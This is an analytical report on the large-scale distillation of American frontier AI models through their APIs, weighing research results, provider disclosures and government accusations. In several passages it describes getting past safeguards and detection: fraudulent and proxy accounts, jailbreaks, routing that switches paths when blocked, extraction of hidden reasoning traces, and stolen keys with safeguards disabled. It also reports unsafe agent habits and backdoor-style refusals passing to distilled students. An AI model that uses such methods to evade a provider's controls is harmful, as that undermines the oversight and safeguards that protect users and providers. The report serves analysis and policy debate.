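The Apple study also found that distillation saves computing power only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. Even then, ordinary training catches up once the developer has enough data and computing power, though this happens later for larger students. Someone who distils through an API could make this saving, since another company has already paid to train the teacher. But the study's student models learned from the teacher's full probabilities during their initial training, and nobody has established that the same formula holds for fine-tuning on text.

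*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) gives reason for scepticism. It compared distilled networks with random controls, which often matched or exceeded the accuracy gains credited to distillation, and it found that students disproportionately picked up the teacher's errors. Without such controls, researchers may therefore credit the teacher with gains that the extra training alone would have produced. DeepSeek's comparison with reinforcement learning is stronger in this respect than a simple before-and-after test.

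### Coding agents

A coding agent completes a task in many steps, reading files, changing code and running tests. To distil one, researchers record the teacher's whole sequence of steps. *SWE-Next* (2026) uses a typical procedure, in which an expert agent solves tasks taken from real software projects and the researchers use eight chips to fine-tune models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on the records.

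How researchers prepare these records can greatly affect how much a student learns. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) held the teacher, the student and the training fixed and varied only how the records were built. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 software faults, the best method raised a 32-billion-parameter student's success rate by up to 10.8 percentage points over the baselines. The number of stolen exchanges is therefore a poor measure of how much a distiller gained from them.

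A student trained on a teacher's recorded solutions has no example of how to recover from a mistake the teacher never made. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) revived an older remedy, in which the student works on the task and the teacher gives guidance for the situations the student gets into. The resulting 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that the researchers could run. An earlier 32-billion-parameter agent had solved 20.6 per cent.

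Adding reinforcement learning brings further gains. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists scores on the same benchmark for models of about 30 billion parameters. Two that had only fine-tuning scored 20.6 and 52.6 per cent, and two that also had reinforcement learning scored 61.4 and 63.5 per cent. It lists OpenAI's o3, an older frontier model, at 58.4 per cent. These systems use different base models and supporting software, so the figures only suggest what each kind of training adds.

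A student can also go beyond its teacher. *SWE-growth* (2026) combined a teacher's guidance with the student's own practice on a harder set of software faults. With a strong teacher, the student came to solve 20 tasks that neither model had solved before. With a teacher slightly weaker than the student, the student's total rose from 195 to 208 out of 688 tasks. A repeat run might not reproduce this small gain, but if it holds, a distiller could benefit from a model no better than its own, provided the two are good at different things.

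No published experiment reproduces a frontier training run. The largest student in these experiments has 70 billion parameters, and the 800,000 training examples are a twentieth of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint. Larger students could learn more from such a collection, or could gain less because they start closer to the teacher. The benchmarks are public, so the training examples may resemble them, and they test short tasks with checkable answers. Even before the experiments, the students may have learned from commercial models, since DeepSeek found many answers from OpenAI models among the web pages in its training data. Most importantly, the experiments measure how much a finished model improves after fine-tuning, but not how many months a teacher would save a rival company, which is what the company would want to know.

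### What 16 million exchanges would cost

If a distiller bought 16 million exchanges with answers averaging 2,000 tokens, the 32 billion answer tokens would cost about $480,000 at $15 per million. The prompts would cost extra. DeepSeek-R1 used about 8,800 tokens of reasoning per problem on competition mathematics, and answers of that length would cost about $2.1 million.

The distiller then has to train a student model. The table assumes that an hour on one advanced chip costs $2, the rate in DeepSeek's report.

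| Item | Assumption | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 32 billion tokens at $15 per million | $480,000 |
| Fine-tuning a 32B student | The 394 chip-hours for 59,000 examples in *s1*, scaled up to 16 million | $214,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | The 147,000 chip-hours DeepSeek reports for R1, including data preparation | $294,000 |
| Base model | An open-weight model | Free to download |

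The total is just under $1 million. It leaves out failed experiments and staff, and staff would probably cost much more. DeepSeek's report credits more than 150 people, and even a team of 20 at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year. The distiller in this example also starts from a free base model that every competitor has. DeepSeek trained its own base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 460 times as many as the distiller collects.

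The price of the answers would therefore hardly deter a company that can already train models, because it would be a small part of the budget. Doubling the price would hurt honest customers at least as much. In this example the answers also cost more than all the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek reports for R1, so a capable company would buy them more to save time or gain skills it cannot easily train than to save computing power.

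### Whether safeguards pass to the student

A provider protects its model by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate filters that check requests and answers. DeepSeek's own safety tests suggest that this protection may depend heavily on the filters. When given prompts designed to get round the safeguards, DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9 per cent of the time without the company's filtering system and 4.3 per cent with it. A student trained on the model's answers does not come with those filters, which supports the Frontier Model Forum's worry about skills passing on without safety measures.

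A student model can learn its teacher's habit of refusing if the training text contains refusals. Gudibande's student models produced less toxic text as they trained on more ChatGPT conversations, and they similarly learned to decline questionable requests. But the researchers had left ChatGPT's refusals in the training data. A distiller who wants only coding skill would probably never collect refusals, and one who finds them in the data can delete them.

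More surprisingly, a teacher's attitudes can pass to a student through text unrelated to them, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the usual tests of distilled models would miss this, because they check whether the student kept the teacher's skills and ignore safety behaviour.

*Imprinting* (2026) isolates the effect well by having three teachers answer the same science and mathematics questions: one prepared to avoid harm, one prepared to accept harmful requests and one left unchanged. The researchers kept only correct answers, so the training sets contained no harmful requests or refusals. They report that training on such answers can still change how a student behaves.

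Students can pick up bad habits in this way too. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers gave teachers a habit of choosing deletion and trained other agents on the teachers' outputs. Students with 8 billion parameters chose deletion in 35.5 per cent of cases on average, against 1.2 per cent for the comparison model. At 32 billion parameters the figures were 22.8 and 6.6 per cent. Results at the smallest size ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent between training runs, so nobody could predict how strongly a given student would pick up the habit.

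Students learn a teacher's behaviour less easily when it appears only in rare circumstances. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers trained to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. The teachers refused almost every time, but students trained on the teachers' text learned little of this behaviour. Students trained on the teachers' full probabilities learned much more of it. Students could similarly fail to learn a refusal that a provider has trained for one narrow danger, since ordinary answers rarely touch on that danger.

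A student may thus pick up some of its teacher's caution, but a provider cannot count on it. The distiller also has the student's weights and can fine-tune the model further. DeepSeek warns that such training could undo the safety protections of any publicly released model, and the same applies to a student kept private.

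## What AI companies have recorded on their own systems

Most of the evidence that foreign developers have collected frontier models' answers in bulk comes from the providers' own records. A provider that runs its own API can see who pays for an account and the origin, timing and content of its requests.

Suspicions of extraction date back to at least the autumn of 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people they thought might be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclosed their own findings within two weeks of each other.

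### Three campaigns against Claude

Anthropic made the most detailed disclosure. It accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grades for answers, politically safe versions of sensitive questions |
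| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision, agents that operate a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and the coordination of tools |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. Its requests were well suited to training, if Anthropic describes them correctly. In some, it asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, and in others to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. It also had Claude rework questions about dissidents and party leaders, and Anthropic infers that DeepSeek wanted to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

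Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary developers also try new models on the first day, so the switch alone is weak evidence of distillation. But if Anthropic attributed the traffic correctly, a competitor can start collecting a new model's answers almost as soon as the model is released.

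CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank that favours stronger action against China, tries to work out how much training data these exchanges provided. It cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and an estimate by research group Epoch AI that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion. CNAS concludes that each company's share would exceed R1's data by orders of magnitude. An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's data, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The split was also far from equal. If the exchanges were of similar length, MiniMax collected roughly 118 to 314 billion tokens and DeepSeek 1.4 to 3.6 billion, less than it used for R1. The February figures are good evidence of bulk collection by MiniMax, but suggest a much smaller and more selective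 effort by DeepSeek.

### Larger totals in June and September

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Anthropic called this the largest such campaign it knew of. According to Eastland (*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of ‘illicitly’ accessing AI models*), the operators mainly wanted Claude's skill at software engineering and at carrying out long tasks. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters and had no comment for Bloomberg.

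Anthropic followed in September with *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers and gave totals for at least five of them. The Alibaba figure below comes from a Reuters account carried by WDEZ, and the others come from Anthropic (2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
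|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba totals overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The 28.8 million exchanges in the letter average about 640,000 a day. Even if all of them fell in May and early June, at least 122 million of the September total would have to fall in the remaining eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day. That rate is possible, since Anthropic reported a daily peak of nearly 3 million. Either the campaign's daily volume more than tripled after the letter, or Anthropic later recognised earlier traffic it had missed, in which case the June figure was far too low when the senators received it.

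The exchange totals in the September report combine prompts that distillers wrote for training with the everyday work of people who didn't know it was being collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and collected the exchanges. Customers who thought they were using a Chinese model sent confidential material to an American company. One, whom Anthropic considers probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage that tracked a single person through Chengdu. Another exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. Xiaomi allegedly saved its users' sessions and later ran them through Claude to produce training data, and SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A distiller can learn from both kinds of exchange, but the everyday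 work may be more useful because it resembles what customers want.

Anthropic says Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu also recovered full reasoning traces that Claude normally shows only in summary. Most of the collecting was from less capable Claude models, and only one distillation case involved the most capable classes, Fable and Mythos. Zhipu tried to obtain Fable's hacking skills but gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and to the leading model of another American company, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards. One provider's safeguards may therefore lead a distiller to use a competitor's model.

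### OpenAI's memo and Google's report

In a memo to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. The employees had also written code to collect outputs automatically, according to the Reuters report in The News. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Washington institute FDD, adds that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of relying on unauthorised resellers. Neither DeepSeek nor its parent company, High-Flyer, immediately responded to Reuters.

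The passages that news agencies quoted from the memo describe what DeepSeek's employees did but give no totals to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI reported "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, according to the Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). The fuller version in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, reasonably concludes that OpenAI's attempts to block distillation had not ended it.

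Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's memo, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google inferred from the range of questions that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says that it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the traces. The campaign involved far fewer prompts than Anthropic reported, but Muennighoff's team needed only 1,000 well-chosen traces to improve a student model sharply, so this one could have mattered if it had succeeded.

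Google did not name the operator. It blamed extraction attempts on private companies and researchers worldwide, and said it had seen no direct attack on frontier models in 2025 from the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. Those groups used Gemini for tasks such as researching targets and writing code. Google's category is broader than Anthropic's because it covers systematic questioning through legitimate access, even when no false account is involved. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls the report a self-assessment in which Google is both victim and hero, and "intellectual property theft" a somewhat loaded term for the practice.

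In written testimony to the House committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood listed xAI among the companies that had accused Chinese firms of distillation. xAI has itself distilled OpenAI's models.

### Stolen keys

Company records also show people stealing access to a model without training anything on its answers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four members of a network it calls Storm-2139. They lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the network collected API keys that customers had accidentally exposed online, used them to enter Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and disabled some of its safeguards. The network then sold access to others, who made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft had already sued the group, and a court allowed the company to seize a website the network depended on.

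Cancelling a stolen key ends the thieves' access and leaves them with nothing that can replace the model, but a distiller keeps every answer it has collected even after the provider closes its accounts. Providers also look for different signs in their records. A stolen key belongs to a genuine customer who has passed any checks the provider makes, so the warning sign is a sudden change in how the key is used. The sign of a distiller is many accounts that behave alike.

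Some criminal services hide their dependence on a commercial model. Google found that Xanthorox, which its sellers presented as an independent model, ran on commercial APIs whose safeguards the operators had bypassed. Distillers may also buy from criminals. The Chinese campaigns that Anthropic described in September used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). A provider that finds a stolen key in use should therefore consider that the user may be distilling the model, not just seeking free access.

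### From an account to a company

To accuse a company, investigators have to establish that a single operator runs many accounts, is collecting training data and works for that company. CNAS sorts the clues into four kinds: what the user asks for, whom the user claims to represent, where the requests come from and how the account is used over time.

Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts to each other by their identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Such clues are good evidence of a single operator, but that operator may be a proxy reseller. Anthropic relied mainly on request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request, to identify the company behind the accounts. It says that metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it combined metadata with clues about the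 computers involved and compared the timing of the activity with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had observed the same actors. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions.

How much a clue is worth depends on how often it would turn up if the suspicion were wrong. For independent clues, the reasoning takes a simple form:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of clue 1 × strength of clue 2

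The strength of a clue is the probability of seeing it if the suspect is responsible, divided by the probability of seeing it otherwise. Suppose investigators start with odds of 1 to 100 that a group of accounts belongs to a certain developer. They then find a payment card linked to the developer, which has a strength of 50, and a pattern in the timing of the traffic, which has a strength of 10. Multiplying the odds by both strengths gives 5 to 1, a probability of about 83 per cent. If the card turns out to belong to a reseller that serves the whole industry, its strength falls to 1 and the probability falls to about 9 per cent.

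Metadata that identifies individual researchers is the strongest evidence Anthropic has described, since it has few innocent explanations. Product timing is much weaker evidence, because AI companies release models so often that heavy traffic will usually precede some launch. Reports from other companies are weaker corroboration than they seem if the companies exchanged information beforehand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information about distillation, as Eastland notes, so two of them may flag the same network address because of one original finding. Still, Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reasonably treats OpenAI's memo as support for Anthropic's account, since OpenAI also traced the activity to DeepSeek employees.

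Even a correct match with an employee does not establish who ordered the work. Ten engineers whose coding agents each made 500 requests a day would produce 150,000 exchanges in a month, so a small team could have generated DeepSeek's February total without instructions from management. A few employees are less likely to have sent 13 million requests unnoticed. Outsiders cannot check any of the three attributions because Anthropic's February disclosure contains no account records, network addresses or examples of the matching metadata. The company has good reasons to withhold these details, which would help distillers avoid detection and could expose innocent customers.

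### Training runs and campaigns outside the logs

A provider's records normally end when it delivers the answer, so they show who asked for what but not whether anybody trained a model on it. The September report is a partial exception, because some companies allegedly used Claude for the later steps too. Anthropic says that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and start and monitor training runs, and that Zhipu used it to clean reasoning traces and score training data. If so, the records of this work document the intention to train much better than the volume or pattern of requests would.

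The benefit to the finished model is still unknown. CNAS explains that researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, to measure it directly. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues instead that competitive companies would not go to such trouble if the data did not help. This is a reason to expect some benefit, but it is weak evidence of how much, because the answers are cheap. Even 400 billion tokens at $15 per million would cost $6 million, which a large developer might well spend on the chance that the data would help.

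The records also omit campaigns that nobody noticed. Toner told the Senate that the leading American companies detect and prevent misuse "with mixed success". Customers can also use Claude through cloud platforms such as Amazon's. Amazon receives those requests and promises customers not to share their inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer, so Anthropic may see little of this traffic. If a distiller divides a campaign among several platforms, each company sees only part of it.

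CNAS concludes that the true volume is probably far larger than the published figures. That seems likely for the industry as a whole, but a particular total could also be too high, for example if a provider attributes all of a proxy reseller's traffic to one developer and so counts requests from unrelated customers. The rise from 16 million exchanges in February to 151 million for Alibaba alone in September does not measure the growth of distillation, because Anthropic improved its detection during the year. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) later claimed that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent, but the company can compare only the harvesting it is able to recognise.

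### Replies and interests

The accused companies have said little in public about the evidence, but the Chinese government has responded more fully. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, American officials threatened investigations and sanctions over distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations lacked evidence and legal basis, and that they applied a double standard because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner leads, published a translation of the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The ministry also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to depend on copying them. A short interval is evidence against a developer having copied everything, but it does not rule out distillation, because fine-tuning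 can take less than a day and a developer can add a new model's answers to training that is already under way.

Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told China's state-run *Global Times* in June that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. He pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well. Neither he nor the ministry addressed the alleged false accounts, the part of the complaint that common practice excuses least. Fortune (2026) raised the charge of hypocrisy because Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books it had used. That weakens the company's moral position but doesn't affect whether its records are accurate.

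Anthropic and OpenAI made their accusations while asking the government for help. Anthropic argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. In its June letter, it asked for penalties on distillers and for clearer antitrust rules that would let American companies share more information. It was also preparing to go public, and private investors valued it at $965 billion. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, said in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that the dispute could make Anthropic look strategically important to the United States, but he expected investors to worry more that copying would reduce its profits. This gave Anthropic a financial reason to keep quiet, so it is less likely to have invented the campaigns. It could still have chosen the broadest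 definitions and the largest totals.

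## What government agencies, investigators and reporters have documented

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants inside a foreign company. They could learn things that a provider's logs don't show, such as who ordered the collection of a model's answers and whether anyone trained another model on them. The US government accused Chinese developers in April, July and September 2026, more specifically each time, but it has published very little of its evidence. Reporters have found less dramatic material, much of it in public documents.

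### The White House memo and the charge against Moonshot

The first accusation came on 23 April 2026 in NSTM-4, a memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office. He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American frontier models. According to the memo's central passage, quoted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026), the distillers spread their requests over tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The memo names no company (Defense One, 2026).

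The number of accounts in the memo is close to the 24,000 in Anthropic's complaint two months earlier. The government may have counted the accounts itself or repeated what the companies had told it. If it repeated their claims, the memo is not independent evidence.

Kratsios conceded that the copies do not match the full performance of the originals, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. He complained that distillation lets foreign companies release cheap models that look comparable on selected benchmarks. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that he also said companies building on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their own models. His assessment of the copies fits the published experiments, in which student models gained most on narrow tests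 with checkable answers. Other officials have since described the benefit of distillation as much greater.

In July, Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched quickly between several ways of reaching American models. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment before publication.

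Anthropic's September report is hard to reconcile with the government's charge against Moonshot. The report also accused Moonshot, but the only distillation case it linked to the Fable and Mythos classes appears to be Zhipu's abandoned attempt to obtain hacking skills. One of the two accounts is wrong unless Moonshot reached Fable through a reseller or cloud platform whose traffic Anthropic could not see or attribute. In that case, the government has important information that the company lacks.

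### Six companies and a "critical core"

The government's most detailed accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA issued on 8 September as advisory AA26-251A. The agencies accuse six developers of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The last row of the table is based on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

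| Company | Period | American products named | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 | Training V3 and R1 in reasoning, legal work, writing and agent tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Training Kimi K2 and K3; software engineering and mathematics |
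| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Improving Qwen's software engineering and customer-service dialogue |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, two Claude models and three Gemini models | Improving M2's reasoning and software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude and five GPT models | Improving Step 4's coding and agent tasks |
| Z.AI, also called Zhipu | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

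To support their claims, the agencies describe what the distillers did. SecureWorld reports that the advisory mentions groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. The agencies also describe systems that routed requests along the cheapest path to a model, removed identifying information and switched paths when a provider blocked one. StepFun allegedly pooled its employees' subscriptions. MiniMax developed its own software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and tried to convince the tool that it was a MiniMax product. MiniMax had no permission to use Claude Code in China, but using it to write software is not distillation.

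Anthropic had already reported in February that MiniMax moved its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. The advisory repeats both points, so it is not independent confirmation of them. But a single provider would struggle to reconstruct the advisory's details about routing systems from its own logs, which suggests that the agencies combined several providers' records or had a source closer to the companies.

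The state-run *Global Times* objected that the agencies provided no evidence. The objection is fair if evidence means documents or records that outsiders can examine. Still, a company could rebut a dated claim about a named model more easily than a vague one, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six responded to requests for comment.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If the agencies follow that convention, they allow a 20 to 45 per cent chance that Beijing did not know. Knowing about the campaigns is also a lesser charge than directing them, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed them.

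The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which mainly show that the companies wanted the answers. Muennighoff's experiment showed that the amount of distilled data is a poor guide to how much it helps. Billions of distilled tokens are also a tiny amount compared with the trillions on which DeepSeek trained its base model, though they could still be very important in the last stages of training, where developers use far fewer examples. The agencies would need training records to establish that they were.

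The agencies also call DeepSeek's stated training cost for V3, $5.6 million, misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's report excluded earlier research and experiments from that figure, so it never measured the full cost of developing the model. Adding the price of the distilled answers would hardly change it, since ten billion tokens at $15 per million cost $150,000. The agencies presumably mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce such data without a teacher model. SecureWorld notes that they offer no cost accounting of their own.

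### Dates that do not fit

The entry on DeepSeek contains an error. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled the 12 listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, so DeepSeek could not have queried either through an ordinary account in that period.

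The release dates of the training targets are a further problem. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the 12 listed models came out after both, including every Claude and Gemini model on the list. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model that the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" were available in time to help train the original V3 and R1.

A more generous reading is possible, because DeepSeek kept using the names R1 and V3 for later versions. It updated R1 in May 2025 and released new versions of V3 throughout the year, ending with V3.2 in December. Answers from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have been used to train V3.2, but not R1, whose last update came out before either model. The agencies' end date would also still be wrong. Perhaps somebody merged findings about several campaigns into one list without adjusting the dates.

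The error does not clear DeepSeek. OpenAI reported that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had evaded its restrictions, and Microsoft's suspicions date from the autumn of 2024, when GPT-4o was available. But the error does weaken the most historically important claim, that DeepSeek used the answers of American models to build the model that startled investors in January 2025, because most of the list is irrelevant to that model.

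Moonshot's list also contains errors. One of its 18 entries, GPT-oss-20b, is an open-weight OpenAI model with a permissive licence, so distilling it counts as authorised even under the Frontier Model Forum's definition. Another, Nano Banana, is a nickname for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which the agencies list separately. Neither mistake affects the central charge about Fable, but both suggest that nobody checked the lists closely before publication, which makes the inclusion of any single model weaker evidence.

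### Chinese papers and official documents

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government papers. Reuters also interviewed officials and people in the industry, most of them anonymously. The documents are better evidence than the interviews because Chinese researchers and companies wrote them for their own purposes.

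In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. Kratsios made much the same argument 17 months later.

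In April 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described a more systematic process. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored it, and trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026 researchers from the same Shanghai university and the food-delivery company Meituan published a method in which GPT-4o wrote plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and a smaller model then learned to organise such teams.

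These papers state outright that the researchers trained Chinese models on answers from American models, which company logs cannot establish. The Alibaba paper is the most significant because Alibaba competes with OpenAI, whose terms restrict such use. But the researchers published their methods under their own names, so they were evidently not hiding them, and a list of training data does not show whether they used false accounts. The quantities are also small. The Shanghai team's set would be less than a tenth of one per cent of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint.

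Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with companies writing software to automate it and hiring specialists to prepare the data. Its 300 documents support that conclusion, but because Reuters was looking for distillation, they cannot show what share of Chinese training data comes from American models. Companies also tend to publish their less valuable methods; GPT-4o was almost two years old when the Meituan paper appeared.

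According to Reuters, the Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. A factory could follow this policy by shrinking a Chinese open-weight model to run on its own machines. The documents therefore make it nearly certain that officials knew about distillation in general, but do not show whether they knew about the campaigns against American providers.

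A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each view suits the side that holds it. The public papers are not enough to settle the question, because they describe additions to existing models.

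### What the House investigation adds

Congressional investigators have grown more certain about extraction. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. At the time, experts disagreed about how DeepSeek had trained R1, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*. A year later the committee listed chips, chipmaking equipment and stolen model capabilities among the Western supplies China needs to field a competitive AI industry.

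On 20 November 2026 the committee published a joint report with the House Homeland Security Committee on American companies' use of Chinese models. Its third finding is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese ones.

The first part relies at least partly on evidence that others had already presented. Over seven months, the committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies use Chinese models, so they can explain why the models appeal to customers but are unlikely to know how the developers trained them. On extraction, the committees drew on the September advisory, and the chairmen's foreword refers to federal investigations. The committees also received classified briefings, which may contain stronger evidence that the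 public cannot assess. The company complaints, the advisory and the House report probably rely on some of the same evidence rather than providing three separate confirmations.

The second part is newer and concerns an open trade in which Chinese developers buy training material from American companies that pay specialists to write, label and check it. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a *Forbes* estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with such vendors. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a Chinese article based on *New York Post* reporting, names four vendors that also serve American AI companies: Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing. None answered the *Post*'s questions. Mercor reportedly earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from China in the second quarter of 2026.

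If the *Forbes* estimate is roughly right, it complicates the claim about a "critical core". Even Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges, at 2,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, would have cost only about $4.5 million. That price understates the answers' value, because another company paid to train the model. But developers who could get everything they needed from Claude and GPT would have little reason to spend a hundred times as much on human work. The trade also gives Chinese companies American expertise without using false accounts or breaking terms of service, so defences against distillation would not stop it.

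### China's reply and the double standard

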